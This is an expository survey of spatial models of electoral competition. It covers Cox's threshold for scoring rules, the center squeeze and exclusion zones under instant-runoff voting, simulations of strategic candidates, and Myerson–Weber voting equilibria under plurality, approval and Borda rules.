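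Cahan and colleagues call a rule convex if each step down the ballot loses no more points than the step before it. For every convex rule except the Borda count, c is above 1/2, so the candidates cannot all share a position in equilibrium. Convex rules also have no spread-out equilibria, except for some rules in which points fall to zero in equal steps and more than half the places earn nothing. Plurality voting is the simplest exception. Another is a six-candidate rule with two points for first place, one for second and none below. It has an equilibrium with three candidates at 25 and three at 75. Voters give points only to their nearest two candidates, so each trio competes only for its own half of the electorate. Within that half the rule works like a three-candidate Borda count, so the trio stands at the half's median.

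The Borda count has no spread-out equilibria, and neither does any other rule in which each step near the top of the ballot is worth as much as the matching step near the bottom. The only equilibrium under these rules has every candidate at the median. There are also no spread-out equilibria if voters must vote for a fixed number of candidates that is at least half the number running. With five candidates and two votes per voter, there is no equilibrium of any kind.

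With four or five candidates, spread-out equilibria exist only if c is above 1/2 and all the places between first and last are worth the same. No rule therefore has both convergent and spread-out equilibria. With six candidates, a rule can have both, so a low c allows candidates to converge but doesn't guarantee that they will. For example, if the points are 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, then c is 5/12. All six candidates can settle together at any position from 41.7 to 58.3, or three can settle at 40 and three at 60.

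A high threshold also limits how close together the candidates can be. At least one candidate always scores no more than the average, and if she moved into a gap between two occupied positions, half the voters in it would rank her first. She has no reason to move there only if the gap is no longer than 2(1 − c) of the line. For a similar reason, the outermost candidates must be within 1 − c of the ends. Under plurality voting with ten candidates, 1 − c is a tenth, so some candidates must stand at 10 or farther left and others at 90 or farther right.

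*Electoral Competition under Best-Worst Voting Rules* (Cahan and Slinko, 2016) examines rules under which each voter gives one point to her first choice, takes w points away from her last choice, and gives the others nothing. If w is 0, this is plurality voting. If w is 1 or more, the candidates all share a position. If w is between 0 and 1, they form the same clusters as under plurality voting, but closer to the center, because a candidate on the far left gets the negative votes of people on the right. Cahan and Slinko see this as an advantage, since choosing w could give voters some variety without the extremes of plurality voting. They say that nobody has used these rules in practice.

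The following table gives the equilibria of six rules with four candidates and voters who lie evenly from 0 to 100.

| Points from first place to last | c | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (plurality) | 0.75 | Two at 25, two at 75 |
| 1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.725 | None |
| 1, 0, 0, −0.5 | 0.58 | Two at 37.5, two at 62.5 |
| 1, 0, 0, −1 | 0.5 | All at 50 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 (Borda) | 0.5 | All at 50 |
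| 1, 1, 1, 0 (antiplurality) | 0.25 | All at one point, anywhere from 25 to 75 |

A recount of the plurality slate would miss these differences, because all four candidates tie under each rule.

The spread-out equilibria of plurality voting also depend on voters being evenly distributed. If voters instead follow a bell curve, and the two pairs of candidates stand where a quarter and three quarters of the voters lie to their left, each candidate still gets 25 percent. But voters are densest in the middle, and a candidate who moves to the median gets 26.4 percent, so this arrangement is not an equilibrium. Xefteris (2016), in *Stability in electoral competition*, treats it as well known that plurality voting has no equilibrium in most such cases. He shows that if each voter may instead vote for up to k candidates, equilibria exist for a broad class of electorates, including bell curves, exactly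 when k is at least 2. The simplest have candidates at two positions and remain equilibria even if new candidates can enter.

When there are many candidates, plurality voting leads them to spread out much as the voters do. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) proves that, for electorates with a limited number of favorite positions, the share of candidates at each position approaches the share of voters who favor it as the number of candidates grows. Intuitively, if a position has 30 percent of the voters but only 10 percent of the candidates, other candidates gain by moving there.

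### Several seats in a district

The same threshold applies when a district elects several members. If all the candidates take the same position and one moves away, the others remain tied, so she finishes either first or last. With fewer seats than candidates, first place wins a seat and last place does not. The number of seats matters because more seats leave room for more serious candidates. When each voter has one vote and the M candidates with the most votes win, Myerson expects about M + 1 serious candidates, because voters abandon those who are far behind. He cites evidence from Japan, which used this system in districts with up to six seats. With M + 1 candidates, c is M/(M + 1), or 1/2 for one seat and 5/6 for five.

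When three candidates compete for two seats and all stand at 50, each has a two-thirds chance of winning a seat. A candidate who moves to 49 gets 49.5 votes to the others' 25.25 each and is certain to win a seat. With two candidates and one seat, a candidate who makes the same move loses.

*Centripetal and Centrifugal Incentives in Electoral Systems* (1990) extends Cox's analysis to the number of seats in a district and the number of votes per voter. Fewer seats and more votes per voter both draw candidates toward the center. If each voter must vote for V of the K candidates, c is 1 − V/K. With six candidates, that is 5/6 for one vote, 1/2 for three and 1/6 for five. Cox also found a centripetal effect when voters must use all their votes. Otherwise a voter with three votes can cast just one for her favorite, as on a plurality ballot. Extra votes have a different effect if voters may give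 several to the same candidate, since those votes then don't have to go to second and third choices.

Spreading out is less harmful when there are several winners. If ten candidates each appeal to a different tenth of the voters and five of them win, half the voters have a representative who shares their position. If four candidates each appeal to a different quarter and one wins, only a quarter of the voters do. More generally, Myerson says a majority can feel well represented if there are no more than twice as many serious candidates as seats.

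Proportional systems leave even more room for positions far from the center. Under list proportional representation, voters choose between party lists, and each party gets seats roughly in proportion to its votes, so a party can win seats without finishing ahead of any other. In a five-seat district using the common D'Hondt formula, any party with more than a sixth of the vote is certain of a seat. Suppose a party stands at 10 and its nearest rival at 25. The party gets the 17.5 percent of voters to the left of 17.5, which is enough for a seat. In a one-seat district, that share would usually win nothing. The party could still gain votes by moving toward 25, so the system permits an extreme position but doesn't by itself make it the best one.

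The assumption that candidates try to win as many votes as possible also fits this system better than plurality voting, because every extra vote can bring a party closer to another seat, whereas under plurality voting only finishing first counts. Equilibria like the one with pairs at 25 and 75 may therefore describe proportional systems better. Calvo and Hellwig (2011), in *Centripetal and Centrifugal Incentives under Different Electoral Systems*, later tested Cox's claim that larger districts encourage more extreme positions.

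The threshold can also apply inside a party. In Brazil's legislative elections, a voter for a party names one candidate on its list, and the candidates with the most votes take the party's seats. Myerson cites a 1995 account by Barry Ames in which each candidate builds a narrow personal base and the parties lose their ideological coherence. A high threshold implies this result, and the threshold is high here because each voter has one vote and there are many candidates. Myerson suggests that approval voting within the list would lower the threshold c to 1/2 and give candidates a reason to appeal to most of the party's supporters.

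### What the results depend on

The condition on F holds for any smooth distribution of voters along the line, including uneven ones, but it assumes that voters rank candidates sincerely. If some voters desert candidates who have little chance of winning, the scores change and a rule may have other equilibria.

It also takes the number of candidates, K, as given, so it cannot show whether a third candidate will run. This matters under plurality voting, where c is 1/2 with two candidates and 2/3 with three. Adding the third candidate turns a contest in which the candidates converge into one with no equilibrium.

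In two or more dimensions, a candidate who steps away from the group is preferred by the voters on one side of a straight cut through the group's position. The group can stay together if no such cut leaves more than a share 1 − c of the voters on one side. Under the Borda count that share is one half, and usually no point divides the electorate in half in every direction, so candidates generally have no position where they can all settle. Rules with a lower c allow a larger share on one side. Caplin and Nalebuff's result implies that, under their conditions, no cut through the average voter's favorite position leaves more than 64 percent on one side. Any rule with c of at most 0.36, such as antiplurality voting with three or more candidates, therefore has a convergent equilibrium at that position.

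Spread-out equilibria, unlike convergent ones, depend heavily on what the candidates want. Suppose three candidates stand at 40, 60 and 70 under plurality voting, with the 100 voters again spread evenly from 0 to 100. They get 50, 15 and 35 votes. If they want as many votes as possible, the one at 40 gains by moving toward 60. If they only want to win, she has no reason to move because she is already winning, and neither of the others can win by moving. If the one at 60 moved to 39, for example, she would get 39.5 votes, but the one at 70 would win with 45. These positions are therefore an equilibrium for candidates who only want to win, although three candidates who want as many votes as possible have no equilibrium. Karpov and colleagues show that, for three candidates who only want to win, spread-out equilibria exist whenever a second place is worth less than half as much as a first. None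 exist when it is worth half or more, so c = 1/2 is also the dividing line for these candidates.

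## How elimination rounds treat central candidates

The Cox threshold applies to rules that add up points in a single count. Instant-runoff voting (IRV) counts in rounds, so lower rankings help only candidates who are still in the race when those rankings are counted. Central candidates often struggle to avoid elimination because rivals on both sides take first-choice votes from them.

### The center squeeze

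Suppose 100 voters are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each prefers the closest candidate. Three candidates at 20, 50 and 80 get 35, 30 and 35 first-choice votes. The one at 50 is eliminated and the other two tie, although she would have beaten either of them 65 to 35. This is called a center squeeze. It happens when a central candidate who would beat each rival head to head is eliminated because she has too few first-choice votes. Nick Begich lost this way in Alaska in August 2022.

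If the outer candidates stand at 10 and 90 instead, they get 30 first-place votes each and the candidate at 50 gets 40. One of the outer candidates drops out, all 30 of that candidate's votes go to the candidate at 50, and she wins by 70 to 30.

To find the tipping point, put the outer candidates at d and 100 − d. The first places are then:

candidate at 50: 50 − d

each outer candidate: 25 + d/2

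If her two rivals stand at d and 100 − d, the central candidate gets 50 − d votes and each rival gets 25 + d/2. She therefore drops out if d is more than 16.7, a sixth of the line. This makes moderate rivals more dangerous to her than extreme ones. Rivals at 5 and 95 leave her 45 votes, while rivals at 40 and 60 leave her 10.

She may still be able to win by leaving the center. A candidate between two rivals gets half the voters between them, wherever she stands in that gap, so with rivals at 20 and 80 she gets 30 first-place votes. But her position affects how many votes each rival gets. If she moves from 50 to 39, the candidate at 20 gets 29.5 votes and is eliminated, and she then beats the one at 80 by 59.5 to 40.5. She wins from any position between 20 and 40 or between 60 and 80. If the rivals stand closer to the center, at 24 and 76, she has to stand between 24 and 28 or between 72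 and 76. If they stand at 25 and 75, she can't win from any position between them.

Atkinson and Ganz (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, studied a similar moderate, who faces one candidate drawn at random from the voters on the left and one from the voters on the right. They found that she has to take more extreme positions to win as the electorate polarizes. If she stays at the median, she tends to do better when only voters who are already far from the center move farther out, because the partisan candidates become more extreme and leave more of the voters in the middle to her. She tends to do worse when all voters move outward, because fewer of them are near her.

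McCune and Wilson note that the squeeze can also happen when policy has several dimensions. In their spatial simulations, IRV rarely elected the weakest candidate by any of several measures, but when it did, a center squeeze had usually occurred.

### What IRV guarantees

The same arithmetic also protects moderate candidates from extreme ones. An exclusion zone is a range of positions that always contains the winner if it contains any candidate. With evenly spread voters, the middle two-thirds of the line, from 16.7 to 83.3, is an exclusion zone for IRV. Tomlinson and colleagues prove this by following the vote count.

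1. Suppose the count has reached the point where only one candidate, X, remains inside the zone, and she has rivals on both sides. The nearest they can be is just below 16.7 and just above 83.3. X gets half the gap between them, which is more than a third of the votes.
2. At least three candidates remain, so somebody has less than a third. That person drops out, and X stays in.
3. The same happens in each later round until X has no rivals left on one side. She is nearer to 50 than anyone outside the zone, so she then has a majority.

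No smaller zone centered on 50 works, because two candidates just outside it could cause a candidate at 50 to be eliminated. If nobody stands in the middle two-thirds, the candidate nearest to 50 wins.

Plurality voting does not protect central candidates in this way. If the candidates stand at 16, 82 and 85, they get 49, 34.5 and 16.5 percent of the vote, so the one at 16 wins under plurality voting despite being outside the middle two-thirds. Under IRV, the candidate at 85 is eliminated and the one at 82 wins by 51 to 49. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that, for almost any distribution of voters, a candidate anywhere except the two ends of the line can win under plurality voting if enough others run in the right places. They prove this by adding candidates around her rivals until each rival has fewer votes than she does.

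The two rules also differ when candidates' positions are random, with each candidate equally likely to be anywhere on the line. IRV then elects someone outside the middle two-thirds only when nobody stands inside it, which happens 3.7 percent of the time with three candidates and 0.4 percent with five. Under plurality voting, the winner's position becomes evenly distributed as the number of candidates grows, so with many candidates about a third of winners come from outside the middle two-thirds.

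With four candidates or fewer and a symmetric electorate, the IRV winner is never more extreme than the plurality winner, apart from ties. With five candidates, the IRV winner can be more extreme. For example, if 100 voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the candidates are at 1, 20, 50, 80 and 100, the candidate at 50 wins under plurality voting with 30 votes. Under IRV, the candidates at 1 and 100 are eliminated first, and their votes pass to the candidates at 20 and 80. Those two then have 35 votes each, so the candidate at 50 is eliminated next, and the winner is at 20 or 80.

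The size of the exclusion zone depends on how the voters are distributed. Tomlinson and colleagues consider electorates that are symmetric around the center. If voters are more concentrated toward the middle, the zone covers the middle two-thirds of them. If they are more concentrated toward the ends, the zone is wider and so guarantees less. For example, when a third of the voters lie below 30 and a third above 70, the zone runs from 10 to 90.

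The result reverses if more than a third of the voters lie below 25 and more than a third above 75. Suppose more than a third lie below 20 and more than a third above 80. If at least one candidate stands at 40 or lower and at least one at 60 or higher, nobody between 40 and 60 can win. Voters below 20 are nearer to any candidate at 40 or lower than to anyone between 40 and 60, and voters above 80 are likewise nearer to any candidate at 60 or higher. A lone candidate in the middle therefore gets less than a third of the first-choice votes.

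Exclusion zones can also help compare voting rules, because a smaller zone gives a stronger guarantee about where the winner will stand. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg prove in *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (2025) that the zones of any rule lie one inside another, so every rule has a smallest one. On a line, the smallest zone of a Condorcet method is the median alone, by Black's theorem. With evenly distributed voters, the smallest zone of IRV is the middle two-thirds of the line. For plurality voting, it is the whole line except its two ends, provided that no two candidates share a position.

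IRV can lose this guarantee when policy has more than one dimension. If voters fill a rectangle or a box evenly, IRV's only exclusion zone is the whole space. The proof for a square starts at the center, which any exclusion zone must contain because it beats every other position one to one. In the first of a series of elections, a candidate at the center loses to someone farther out. Each winner then loses the next election, until the last winner is in a corner. The zone must contain all of these winners. A candidate in a corner loses to every other position one to one, so the zone must contain those positions too.

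Some irregular spaces do have smaller zones. One example is a long, thin strip with a large triangle at one end, which holds about 60 percent of the voters, and a small triangle at the other. If anyone runs elsewhere, IRV cannot elect a candidate from the small end. The same researchers also examined 56 networks of school friendships, assuming that students prefer candidates who are fewer friendship links away. Of these networks, 33 probably have an exclusion zone smaller than the whole network. But the zones contain 95 percent of the students on average, so they rule out few potential winners.

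### When candidates choose where to stand

These theorems don't show which position a candidate should take. Tomlinson and colleagues describe their candidates as "level-0" players, who choose positions at random. A "level-1" player takes the best position against level-0 players. The paper's formulas for three candidates show that if voters are spread evenly along the line and two rivals choose positions at random, the third candidate's best position is 50 under both plurality voting and IRV. A candidate there wins 58 percent of the time under plurality voting, 67 percent under IRV, and always under a Condorcet method.

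The 67 percent is an average of two cases. Under IRV, the candidate at 50 always wins if both rivals are on the same side of her, but only a third of the time if there is one on each side. Her chances are therefore worse if her rivals deliberately take positions on opposite sides of her.

IRV has some equilibria in which everyone stands at the median and others in which nobody does. Suppose all the candidates are at 50 and one moves to 49. She leads the first count with 49.5 votes. But as the others drop out, their votes pass to those still at 50, and the last of them wins with 50.5. So nobody gains by moving. *Many-Candidate Nash Equilibria for Elections Involving Random Selection* (Rosenthal, 2017) proves that an equilibrium with everyone at the median exists for any number of candidates, under certain rules for ties, both when candidates drop out one at a time and in top-two runoffs.

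Two candidates at 40 and two at 60 are also in equilibrium. Each has 25 first-place votes and a one-in-four chance of winning. If one of them moves to 50, she gets only 10 first-place votes and is eliminated immediately. If she moves farther from the center, she can't win the last round because her opponent will be closer to the median. If she joins the pair on the other side, her chance of winning falls to one in six. A newcomer at 50 would also be eliminated immediately. Under a Condorcet method, a candidate who moved to 50 would win.

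*The Hotelling-Downs model with runoff voting* (2012) contains a general result of this kind for runoff elections with three or more candidates who want to win office. There are usually several equilibria, some with everyone at the median and some with candidates apart, but only those with candidates apart survive if newcomers are free to enter. A newcomer can always join a crowd at the median and have the same chance of winning as everyone else. But if two candidates are at 40 and two at 60, a newcomer who joins the pair at 40 in a two-round runoff splits their votes three ways, and the two at 60 reach the second round. Under IRV she would still have a one-in-six chance, because votes for the three at 40 combine again as candidates are eliminated.

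### A simulation with strategic candidates

With several equilibria, theory alone can't tell where candidates will end up. One computer simulation tries to find out by letting five candidates adjust their positions before the election. The voters follow a bell curve along a line. They see each candidate's position with a small random error, so candidates who stand close together share votes fairly evenly. The candidates start at random points, drawn from a narrower bell curve than the voters'. Each then tries out nearby positions and takes the one with the highest utility, according to this formula:

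utility = max(0, 1 − distance moved / flexibility) × chance of winning

Flexibility is 0.7 standard deviations of the voters' positions (about two-thirds of voters are within one standard deviation of the median). A candidate who moves half that distance gets half as much from winning as one who stays where she started, and a candidate who moves the full distance gets nothing from winning. Candidates can adjust their positions in three rounds, and the range of moves shrinks each time to reflect the credibility that politicians lose by changing positions late in a campaign.

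A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, estimates the chance of winning, because running many elections for every position each candidate considered would have taken too long. The network learned from 100,000 simulated elections. Given the positions of a candidate's four rivals, it estimates her chance of winning from each of 21 segments of the line.

In the simulation, IRV winners formed two groups, one on each side of the center, even though most voters were near the middle. Candidates avoided the center, and those who stood near it rarely won. Under minimax, the Condorcet method tested, nearly all candidates moved close to the median. In a further test of 1,000 elections, each run under both rules with the same voters and starting positions, the minimax winner had a smaller average distance from voters than the IRV winner in all but two.

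The simulation also changes Merrill's social utility efficiency by comparing the winner with the best and average candidates as they were before any candidate moved. A rule can no longer improve its score by drawing all the candidates to worse positions, and it can score above 100 percent if it draws them to better ones.

Candidates avoid the center because rivals on either side can take enough first-place votes to eliminate whoever stands there. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 100, with A at 20 and B at 50, and C enters at 72. A, B and C get 35, 26 and 39 percent of first-place votes, so B drops out and C, who is nearer to the center than A, wins by 54 to 46. If D also enters at 86, she takes votes from C, who drops out first with 18 percent. D drops out next, and B beats A by 65 to 35. D's entry has moved the winner from 72 to 50, farther from her own position. She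 would have a better chance of winning if she took C's position.

### Two readings of one-sixth

A candidate at the median drops out if her two rivals stand one on each side of her, between the 17th and 83rd percentiles of the electorate, and she survives if they are farther out. The exclusion zone has the same limits for the same reason.

When candidates' positions are fixed, IRV favors moderates, because nobody in the outer sixths of the line can win if someone else is in the middle two-thirds. But if candidates can move, an extreme candidate has a reason to move into the middle two-thirds, where she can help squeeze out the candidate at 50. IRV can therefore discourage candidates from taking positions near the ends of the line and also from taking positions at its center.

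Inside the exclusion zone, candidates have reasons to move both toward the center and away from it. The candidate nearer to the median wins the last round, but rivals on both sides can keep her from reaching it. This is why positions like 40 and 60, which are well inside the zone, can be stable under IRV. A candidate who moved from either one to the median would lose.

### How far the simulation's result depends on its assumptions

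The simulation's starting positions make the squeeze more likely. The simulation draws them from a bell curve about half as wide as the voters', so nearly all candidates begin within the middle two-thirds of the electorate. It also discards any set of candidates who are all on one side of the center. A candidate near the median is therefore likely to start with close rivals on both sides.

The candidates stay apart because their flexibility is limited. If they could all move freely, they would reach an equilibrium at the median, but a candidate who starts far from it gains little or nothing by winning there. Limited flexibility seems a reasonable assumption for established politicians, but the simulation is less informative about newcomers who can choose any position.

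The chances of winning are also only estimates. There are about four million ways to place five candidates in 21 segments, and the network was trained on about one million examples. It therefore had to estimate the chances for many arrangements it was not trained on, and its estimates may be less reliable for the unusual arrangements that strategic candidates produce.

The figure of two in 1,000 measures how often IRV did worse, but not by how much. If voters' positions follow a bell curve, their average distance is 0.80 standard deviations from a winner at the median and 0.90 from a winner half a standard deviation off the median. The simulation would count the second winner as worse every time, although the average distance is only about an eighth greater.

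Paszkowska (2022), in *Analysis of Voting Rules in the 1D-Euclidean Model with Strategic Candidates*, ran a simulation with different assumptions, in which 100 candidates had no attachment to their starting positions. In each round of the simulation, one random candidate looked at 100 simulated elections and moved to the nearby position where winners had been most common. When voters formed a single bell curve, all the candidates gathered at or near its center under IRV. When voters formed two distant groups, the candidates divided between them. Under the Condorcet method, they moved toward the median voter.

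Paszkowska's candidates imitate past winners instead of working out their own chances against their current rivals, and they can move up to two standard deviations at a time. Both assumptions make it easier for them to cluster, and a cluster at the median is stable under IRV. The result is also fairly rough because candidates choose among positions 0.4 standard deviations apart, so those "near the center" may still be some distance from it. In the other simulation, candidates work out their own chances but can move only short distances, and they end up on both sides of the center. These outcomes resemble the two kinds of equilibrium under IRV.

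So IRV sometimes drives candidates from the center. This happens when they start on different sides and are unable or unwilling to move far, which seems closer to most elections between established parties than a crowd of 100 candidates who copy each other. In both simulations, Condorcet methods draw candidates toward the median. Atkinson and Ganz also argue in *Robust Electoral Competition* that these methods create stronger competitive pressure for representative results than plurality voting or IRV.

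### Electorates built from surveys

Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, simulated elections in every state using a survey of more than 50,000 Americans instead of assuming that voters follow an even spread or a bell curve. They placed voters on a line according to how strongly they identified with the Democrats or Republicans, which in most states produced a large group at each end. They then picked four voters at random as the candidates, had everyone rank all four by distance, and repeated this 100,000 times per state. On average, IRV winners were farther from the median voter than Condorcet winners, and the difference was largest in the most polarized states.

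McCune and colleagues asked whether this result would hold under more realistic voting. They used the same survey but placed voters mainly by how liberal or conservative they called themselves. One version of their electorate has three clusters, and another has two because it moves many middle-of-the-road voters toward the party they favor. They compared six models of how people vote. The table gives the winner's distance from the median voter on a 100-point line, averaged over all states, with four candidates and the two-cluster electorate. The gap is how much farther, in percent, the IRV winner is from the median voter than the Condorcet winner is.

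| Voters' behavior | Condorcet | IRV | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes and ranks all four candidates | 10.1 | 14.2 | 40.6% |
| Voters misjudge positions by up to 14 points | 10.1 | 14.1 | 39.6% |
| People vote only if a candidate is within 14 points | 14.0 | 18.2 | 30.0% |
| Randomly chosen voters rank only one or two candidates | 12.9 | 15.2 | 17.8% |
| Voters rank only candidates within 26 points | 14.4 | 14.8 | 2.8% |
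| Misjudgment, abstention and the 26-point limit together | 17.3 | 18.3 | 5.8% |

The gap almost disappears when voters rank only the candidates near them, mainly because the Condorcet winner's distance from the median rises from 10.1 to 14.4 points while the IRV winner's hardly changes. A central candidate wins head-to-head contests with the help of voters on the opposite side from her opponent. Suppose 41 voters are at 10, 20 at 50 and 39 at 90, with candidates at 15, 50 and 85. If everyone ranks all three, the candidate at 50 beats the one at 15 by 59 to 41, because the voters at 90 prefer her. If voters rank only candidates within 26 points, the voters at 90 rank neither, and she loses by 41 to 20.

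The result depends more on which voters leave candidates out than on how many do. McCune and colleagues modeled two kinds of short ballot, both set to match American ranked-choice elections, in which about a third of voters rank only one candidate. If those voters are a random third, the gap is still 17.8 percent. It falls to 2.8 percent only if voters leave out candidates because those candidates' positions are far from their own. McCune and colleagues know of no thorough research on why people cast short ballots. They point out that a voter may have good reason to rank distant candidates, for example to place the one she likes least last.

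Even when everyone ranks all the candidates, the gap is smaller in some other versions, at about 30 percent with four candidates and the three-cluster electorate and 16 percent with three candidates and the two-cluster one. The two rules can also elect different candidates when the gap is small. In one set of simulated Michigan elections, IRV and Condorcet winners were about equally far from the median on average, but the rules elected different candidates about 35 percent of the time. IRV tended to elect somewhat liberal or middle-of-the-road candidates, and the Condorcet method more often elected somewhat conservative ones.

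Condorcet methods did not always produce the most moderate winners, either. With four candidates, the two-cluster electorate and all three realistic features together, the Borda count produced the winners nearest to the median in 21 states and the Bucklin method in 29, counting the District of Columbia as a state. Condorcet methods did so in none. The Bucklin method adds second-place votes to first-place votes, then third-place votes, until a candidate has a majority.

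McCune and colleagues conclude that candidates have much less incentive to move to the center under Condorcet methods than the earlier simulations suggested. Their evidence is indirect, because both studies draw candidates at random from the voters and keep their positions fixed. They call this a citizen-candidate approach, but no citizen decides whether to run. The averages show where candidates tend to win against randomly placed rivals, which would matter to a level-1 candidate, but not what happens when the rivals also respond.

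Whether candidates are placed at random or choose their positions matters especially for IRV. Some random candidates stand near the median, and they win fairly often when no rivals bracket them. If rivals choose their positions, they may bracket the center more often, and the gap between IRV and Condorcet methods could be larger than it appears in the table. But short ballots could also weaken the incentive to move to the median under a Condorcet method, because a candidate who moves there may lose first-place rankings without gaining lower rankings from voters on the far side. Neither the survey models nor the two simulations of strategic candidates can test this, because none of them combines candidates who move with voters who leave some candidates off their ballots.

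## When voters and candidates are both strategic

The Cox threshold and the simulations of IRV assume sincere voting. If voters are strategic, a candidate who foresees how they will vote may choose a different position. Economists usually study such elections as a two-stage game. Candidates first choose their positions, then voters see those positions, judge who is likely to win and choose their ballots. A candidate can't tell which position is best without knowing how voters would react to each one, so the analysis begins with the voters.

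### Expectations that confirm themselves

One ballot can change the result only if two candidates are in a close race for first place. A voter who cares only about who wins should therefore consider which close races are most likely. In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Myerson and Weber (1993) base their three-part concept of a voting equilibrium on this idea.

1. Voters have beliefs about how likely each pair of candidates is to be in a close race for first place.
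2. Each voter casts the ballot that is best for her, given her preferences and these beliefs.
3. The totals justify the beliefs. If A gets more votes than B, a close race between A and any third candidate must be much more likely than one between B and that candidate.

To find her best ballot, a voter rates the candidates. With three of them, her rating of A is:

rating of A = p(AB) × [u(A) − u(B)] + p(AC) × [u(A) − u(C)]

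Here u(A) is her utility if A wins, and p(AB) is the chance that a close race, if there is one, is between A and B. Under plurality voting she votes for the candidate with the highest rating. Under approval voting she approves everyone with a positive rating, and under the Borda count she ranks the candidates by their ratings.

*Approval Voting* (Weber 1995) gives the example of a voter whose utilities for A, B and C are 10, 5 and 0. She thinks the chances are 0.7 for a close race between A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 0.1 for B and C. Weighting the differences in utility by these chances gives ratings of 5.5 for A, −3 for B and −2.5 for C. Under plurality or approval voting, she votes for A alone. Under the Borda count, she ranks C, her least favorite, second because B is the more dangerous rival to A. If she thought all three races equally likely, she would vote sincerely under each rule,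 and under approval voting she would vote for the candidates she likes better than average.

Myerson and Weber prove that every election has at least one voting equilibrium, and some have several. In Weber's main example, 60 of 100 voters support two similar candidates, A and B, and the other 40 support C. Of the 60, half have utilities of 10 for A, 9 for B and 0 for C, and half have 9 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C. The 40 who support C have utilities of 10 for C and 0 for A and B.

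Suppose everyone expects a close race between A and C in a plurality election. To the 30 voters who like B best, a vote for A is worth about 9 and a vote for B about 0, because they see almost no chance that a vote for B will matter. They vote for A, who beats C by 60 to 40. B gets no votes, so the voters were right to ignore her. If everyone had instead expected a close race between B and C, B would have won by 60 to 40 by the same reasoning, and A would have received no votes. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, and the voters' preferences don't favor one over the other.

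In a third equilibrium, A and B look equally strong, so each keeps her 30 supporters and C wins with 40. Weber compares it to the 1970 US Senate election in New York, when two candidates split the liberal vote and a Conservative won with 39 percent.

The following table gives the equilibria of this example under three rules.

| Rule | Likely close races | Totals for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A and C | 60, 0, 40 |
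| Plurality | B and C | 0, 60, 40 |
| Plurality | A and C, or B and C, equally likely | 30, 30, 40 |
| Approval | A and C | 60, 30, 40 |
| Approval | B and C | 30, 60, 40 |
| Approval | A and B, nine times as likely as either other pair | 40, 40, 40 |
| Borda | A and B, 28 times as likely as either other pair | 100, 100, 100 |

Approval voting has no equilibrium in which C is the clear winner. If A and B both trailed C, their supporters would approve both to stop C, and C would fall behind. The three-way tie is possible because once A and B are both strong, each one's supporters want to stop helping the other. At odds of nine to one, they are indifferent between approving both and approving only their favorite, and a third approve both.

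The Borda count always ends in a three-way tie here. If voters expected a race between A and B only, the 60 supporters of A and B would all put C second to hurt their favorite's rival, and C would win with 140 points. In equilibrium, a third of them still put C second, although C is their last choice.

### Which positions can win

In the first stage, candidates choose positions. Myerson and Weber call a set of positions, together with a voting equilibrium, a positional equilibrium if no candidate has a promising move. Their test is lenient. A likely winner stays where she is if moving could lead to even one voting equilibrium in which she loses or has more rivals for victory. A candidate with no chance of winning stays where she is if no move would make her a likely winner.

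When voters and candidates are both strategic, plurality voting allows almost any outcome. Rivière (2003) shows how in *Comparing Electoral Systems*. Suppose that voters are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with candidates L at 20, M at 50 and R at 90. If voters were sincere, L and M would get 35 votes each and R would get 30. If everyone expects a close race between L and R, nobody votes for M. L then beats R by 55 to 45, although M would win head-to-head against L by 65 to 35 and against R by 70 to 30.

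Nobody gains by moving. L is already winning, and voters ignore M wherever she stands. R could apparently win at 60, which is nearer to the median than L is, but she stays at 90 because voters might respond to the move by expecting a race between L and M instead. Weber suggests that R's supporters might expect everyone else to reject her as untrue to her ideals. They would then desert her too, M would win by 65 to 35, and voters' new expectation would also prove correct.

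The same construction works for a winner at any position z between 0 and 50, with the other two candidates at 50 and 100 − z/2. Its mirror image covers the other half of the line. Rivière proves that with three or more candidates, any policy strictly between the two ends can win.

This result depends on voters changing their beliefs abruptly when a candidate moves. R loses all her support by moving, while M cannot gain any. If voters continued to see L and R as the two contenders, R could move from 90 to 79 and win by 50.5 to 49.5. L would then have a reason to move inward too, and both would end up at the median, as in the Hotelling–Downs game. Rivière accepts that unrestricted beliefs are sometimes unrealistic and give expectations a very large influence. The theorem shows that strategic voting does not guarantee a moderate winner under plurality voting, but it does not establish how often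 extreme candidates would win.

Voters' expectations can also protect established parties from better ones with the same policy. Myerson imagines one corrupt and one honest party on the left, and the same on the right. If voters expect a close race between the two corrupt parties, each voter backs the corrupt party on her side, even if she cares more about corruption than about policy. In another equilibrium, nobody votes for a corrupt party.

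Two-round runoffs don't guarantee a moderate winner either. Suppose L is at 30, M at 50 and R at 70, and voters think the only open question in the first round is whether L or R will get an outright majority. They divide equally between L and R, so M misses the second round, which she would have won. If L moved to 40, voters might instead expect M and R to compete to face L in the second round. L would beat R but lose to M, so all voters above 45 would vote for M, who would win in the first round with 55 percent. In every equilibrium Rivière finds for runoffs, at least two candidates are equally far from the median, but they can be a long way from it. She assumes that candidates keep their positions between rounds. If they could move after the first round, both finalists would go to the median.

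### Why approval voting leads to the median

Myerson and Weber find that in every positional equilibrium under approval voting, at least one candidate takes the median position, and a candidate at that position is the likely winner. This holds for any number of candidates and under the same lenient test.

The reason is that a voter can support M without giving up her vote in the race between L and R. Suppose again that the candidates are at 20, 50 and 90 and that everyone expects L to finish first, R second and M last. Voters below 55 approve L and the others approve R. When deciding whether to approve M as well, a voter considers the unlikely case in which M is in a close race. Because L is expected to finish ahead of R, M's rival in that race would almost certainly be L. Everyone above 35 prefers M to L and therefore approves M. The totals are 55 for L, 45 for R and 65 for M, so M wins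 when everyone expects M to finish last.

The argument applies to other slates too. Voters who expect a certain leader approve every candidate they prefer to her, and they approve the leader herself if they prefer her to the expected runner-up. The leader and the runner-up therefore get the votes they would get against each other, and every other candidate gets the votes she would get against the leader. The leader stays ahead only if she would win all these contests, which makes her the Condorcet winner. In the example, M leads with 65 approvals to 35 for L and 30 for R, which is the order voters expected. When positions lie on a line, a candidate at the median is the Condorcet winner, so if the winner stood anywhere else, a losing candidate could move to the median and win.

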